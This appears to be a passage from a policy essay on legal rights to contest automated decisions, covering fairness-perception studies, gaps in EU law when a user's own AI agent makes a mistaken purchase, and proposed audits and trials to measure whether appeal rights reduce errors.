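People may value a right to challenge even if they never use it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They gave 267 people a scenario about a loan application. The scenarios varied in whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision, whether the applicant could contest it, and how high the stakes were.

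Explanations made people feel better informed, and the right to contest made them see the procedure as fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

That last result fits poorly with Article 22, whose protections depend on whether a human took part in the decision. Human oversight may still be useful, because an officer can catch an error even if the applicant feels no better treated. Participants also described tensions that the law has not resolved. They wanted a person involved but also a quick answer, and they wanted the bank to consider individual circumstances while treating everyone alike.

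The participants were judging a scenario, so none of them lost a loan or had a bank ignore their letters. In later work, Pi and colleagues followed 43 actual disputes, in which institutions often denied responsibility and withheld information. A scenario that only promises a review can't capture this. Together, the two studies suggest that a company could gain most of the goodwill from an appeal process just by announcing it, whether or not it ever reversed a decision.

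### When the person's own assistant made the choice

These laws offer almost no help to the parent whose agent bought tickets for the wrong day. Article 22 covers significant decisions that an organisation makes about a person, but the museum agent made a minor decision on the parent's behalf. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk uses by organisations, which don't include shopping for tickets. The Digital Services Act would help if a platform removed the parent's review of the museum, but not with the purchase.

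Ordinary consumer law offers limited protection here. EU shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but the rule excludes leisure services booked for a specific date. So the parent would have to rely on the reseller's refund policy or dispute the choice with the agent's developer, who never saw it.

Even the visitor who was refused a discount by the museum's automated check might have no case under Article 22, because a few euros hardly count as a significant effect. The law's procedures apply only to serious decisions, which is sensible given the resources a review takes. Everyday delegation therefore depends on the product's design, which partly explains the appeal of regulating interfaces directly, as Feng and colleagues propose.

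A single case can involve both kinds of delegation. Suppose the loan applicant had asked her own agent to fill in the bank's form, and the agent had copied an income of 2,400 from an old tax return. She could still contest the refusal, because the bank made it, and ask for a review with the right income. Article 22 would give her no claim against the agent for the unstated assumption that caused the refusal. To prove what happened, she would need a trace showing where the number came from.

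### Data that would show whether rights work

Institutions mostly publish the number of appeals and the share that succeed. To judge the effect of a right to challenge, researchers would also need to know how many decisions the institution made, how many people learned that software was involved, how long reviews took, and whether the institution changed its rule afterwards. Most importantly, they would need an error rate for the decisions nobody challenged.

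An auditor could estimate the error rate among unchallenged refusals by drawing a random sample and having independent reviewers decide each case again, with the applicant's help where the file might be wrong. About 385 cases would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. For Medicare Advantage, that sample would be better evidence about the 2.8 million unchallenged refusals than the hundreds of thousands of appeals are.

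A bank could also test how much the design of a right matters. Half of its refused applicants would get the usual letter, and the other half would get one that shows the income and debts on file and offers a simple way to correct them and a review by someone outside the lending team. A trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of refusals the bank corrects.

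California's rules would let researchers study the effects of a right to challenge across a whole market. Many lenders, landlords and employers use the same systems in several states, so researchers could compare their decisions in California with those in states without such rules, before and after the rules start in January 2027. They should audit unchallenged refusals in both places. If more Californians won appeals but the error rate among unchallenged refusals stayed the same, the right would have helped those who used it without improving the system that refused them.
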